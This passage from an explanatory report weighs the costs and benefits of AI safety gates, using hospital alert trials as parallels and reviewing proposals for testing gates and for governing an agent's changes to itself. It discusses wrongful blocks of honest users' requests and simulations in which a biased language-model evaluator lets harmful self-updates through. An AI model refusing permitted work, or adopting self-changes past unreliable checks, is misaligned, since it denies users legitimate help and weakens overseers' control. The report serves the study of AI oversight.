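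The results don't show whether the stop did more good than harm. Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 orders. At the comparison group's rate they would have dropped about 26, so the stop led them to drop about 85 more. Weighing that against the four delays would require knowing how many serious bleeds were prevented by dropping those orders, and the trial was probably too small to measure that.

### Alerts for kidney injury

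A much larger trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), followed what happened to 6,030 adults in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, has no symptoms of its own, and fewer than half of cases appear in the patient's record. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, software showed a pop-up alert with a link to suggested tests whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. For the other half, it logged the alert without displaying it.

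| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician ordered an intravenous fluid drip within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Clinician recorded the kidney injury | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Injury worsened, or patient needed dialysis or died, within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Patient died within 14 days, all hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Patient died within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Patient died within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

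Clinicians noticed the alerts and changed their care slightly, but patients were no better off. The relative risk of the main outcome (worsening, dialysis or death) was 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.13. The alerts are therefore unlikely to have cut that risk by more than 7%, and the researchers had considered a 20% cut the minimum that would justify interrupting clinicians.

The result at the non-teaching hospitals is alarming, but it is hard to know how much to believe it. With alerts, 59 of 379 patients died, compared with 33 of 386 without them, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (P = 0.003). The death rate at these hospitals two years before the trial was similar to the rate without alerts, at 8.6%, so the comparison group doesn't seem to have been unusually lucky. Before alerts began at the two hospitals where they later looked harmful, the researchers had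 already decided to compare hospitals.

But they hadn't planned to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals, and noticed the pattern only in the data. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and a Bonferroni correction for all 31 would require a P value below about 0.0016. The difference between the two kinds of hospital in the alerts' effect on deaths just meets that threshold (P = 0.001), but the difference in their effect on the main outcome doesn't (P = 0.006). Adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start also lowered the estimated increase in the risk of death from 82% to 58%.

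The researchers also could not find out how the alerts might have caused deaths. Extra fluids, medicines, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain them. Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and say it would be premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. They also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", but a hypothesis-generating result cannot establish that.

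Later research suggests a similar overall effect. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* pooled many studies and found that the alerts probably don't reduce deaths by as much as 10%, though they might slow the injury's progress. Patients with alerts also had more dialysis.

Results also varied with the kind of study. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that patients did better with kidney alerts in seven of ten non-randomised studies, while three randomised trials found less benefit and in some cases possible harm. Wilson and colleagues mention one study of 64,512 patients in which deaths fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a hospital system introduced alerts, but care could have improved for other reasons. AI operators usually have only before-and-after figures like these.

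Some alerts do better. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) describes a later trial, with more than 5,000 participants, of alerts that identified patients taking medicines that could make their kidney injury worse. Clinicians stopped more of these medicines, but patients did better in only one subgroup, and that result deserves the same caution as the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals. In a trial reported in APhA's *Electronic prompts could improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia*, prompts reduced the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics by 28.4%, and hospital stays did not get longer. The prompts were meant to reduce overuse of these antibiotics, so the changed decisions were most of the benefit, and the outcome data were needed mainly to check that patients were no worse off.

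### What carries over to AI gates

Strom's stop is the closer parallel because, like a strict AI gate with a verified-access programme, it blocked something dangerous but left a slow way through for people who needed it. Four patients still got their treatment late. An operator therefore can't assume that an exemption process prevents harm from wrongful blocks, and should check how long urgent cases take to get through it.

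The kidney alerts only gave information, and clinicians could dismiss them, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when a gate refuses a request. But operators can still learn from how Wilson and colleagues monitored their trial. An outside board checked the results for signs of harm four times, always with all six hospitals combined. The non-teaching hospitals had only 13% of the patients, so many extra deaths there could go unnoticed in the total. An operator that tracks only its overall task completion rate could likewise miss serious harm to a small group.

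Strom's ethics board wrongly expected the stop to be plainly beneficial. The boards overseeing the kidney trial waived patients' consent because they thought an alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare, and they were wrong too if the non-teaching result is real. People who run AI gates could easily make the same mistake about refusals, since declining to answer can feel like doing nothing.

The largest difference is that AI safety gates face adversaries, whereas no clinician in either hospital trial was trying to injure a patient. Because attackers adapt, an estimate of how much harm a gate prevents could be out of date within weeks. An estimate of how much harm wrongful blocks do to honest users should last longer, though it will change as other tools improve.

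Hospital outcomes are also much easier to study than the harm a gate is meant to prevent. About a fifth of the patients in the kidney trial had the main outcome within 14 days, and the hospitals' own records showed it. Suppose that one in 100 of the harmful requests that get past the invented assistant's gate leads to actual harm. The strict gate misses ten harmful requests in a million and the looser one misses 20, so actual harm would follow from one and two requests in 10 million, respectively. By the sample-size formula used earlier, it would take about 235 million requests through each gate to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The assistant would need 39 years to receive that many.

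By contrast, a trial with a few hundred people in each group can measure the tasks people lose to wrongful blocks. An outcome trial of an AI gate could therefore measure the harm the gate does but probably not the harm it prevents, and publishing only the harm it does would make any gate look purely harmful. To estimate the harm a gate prevents, operators have to rely on staged attacks, investigations of real incidents and judgement.

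### What researchers propose for AI gates

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on checking AI agents, argues that testing each part of an agent is not enough, because failures often come from how the parts work together over many steps. A gate that handles every request as specified can still ruin a long automated job by stopping it halfway. Ordinary software tests also assume that the same input produces the same result, but an agent may take a different route each time.

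Of the 262 papers, 105 dealt mainly with how agents behave and only 14 with whether a system stays reliable over time. That gap is serious for gates because operators change them often and attackers keep studying them. The review counted papers without grading the strength of their evidence, so it shows what researchers have studied but not which methods work.

Catapang's framework for development pipelines includes a design for a gate that other software can call. The caller sends measurements, such as a toxicity score, and the gate returns "pass", "block" or "throttle", along with the threshold behind the decision and an audit record number. This would make contract tests easy to write and let anyone reviewing a block see which rule caused it.

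Before collecting any data, Catapang also fixed a plan for evaluating such gates, so that nobody can adjust the thresholds afterwards to improve the results. Two reviewers who don't know the gate's decisions would label each of 150 proposed changes to an AI system, and 40 incidents in live use, as safe or risky. The main results would be the gate's false-positive and missed-harm rates. Catapang has not reported any results yet. The 150 cases would give only a rough answer; if all of them were safe and the gate blocked eight, the Wilson interval for its false-positive rate would run from 2.7% to 10.2%. The plan would also measure how quickly the gate detects harms, but it doesn't follow the people affected by a wrongful block.

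Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes rules for deciding when an agent may keep a change it has made to itself. An operator could use similar rules for changes to a gate:

1. Freeze the new version and test it on fresh cases that nobody used to build it.
2. Require it to improve on a main goal by a minimum amount set in advance.
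3. Require it to be no more than a set margin worse on anything that needs protecting. This is called a non-inferiority test.
4. Check that it meets all the fixed requirements, such as limits on access to data.
5. Try it on a small share of live traffic, and give someone the authority to stop it.

For the invented assistant, the main goal could be fewer wrongful blocks, with a margin of two percentage points for any rise in the missed-harm rate. Testers could send 150 known harmful requests through both the old gate and the new one. If the new gate lets through none that the old one stopped, the increase is probably below two points, by the rule for zero counts. The looser setting would let through about seven or eight more and fail. But the looser setting is the better choice whenever a missed harm costs less than $9,000. The test can't show which setting is better, because whoever sets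 the margin has already decided how much extra missed harm is acceptable.

Lonkar's rules also allow for mistakes by the evaluator, which matters because operators often use language models to grade gates. Lonkar simulated an evaluator that overrated updates. A rule that used the evaluator's scores unchecked accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. Lonkar's rule, which checks those scores against a more trusted method on a separate sample, accepted no harmful updates. It accepted only about 66% of the good updates with 5,000 cases in each sample, but all of them with 20,000. The simulation tested the statistics under assumptions Lonkar chose, and Lonkar has not tried the rules on a real agent.

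None of these three works reports an outcome trial, in which researchers randomly give people different AI safety gates and compare what happens to the people. Kireyev's analysis of old conversations and Campbell and colleagues' study of a cyber defence competition don't report one either.
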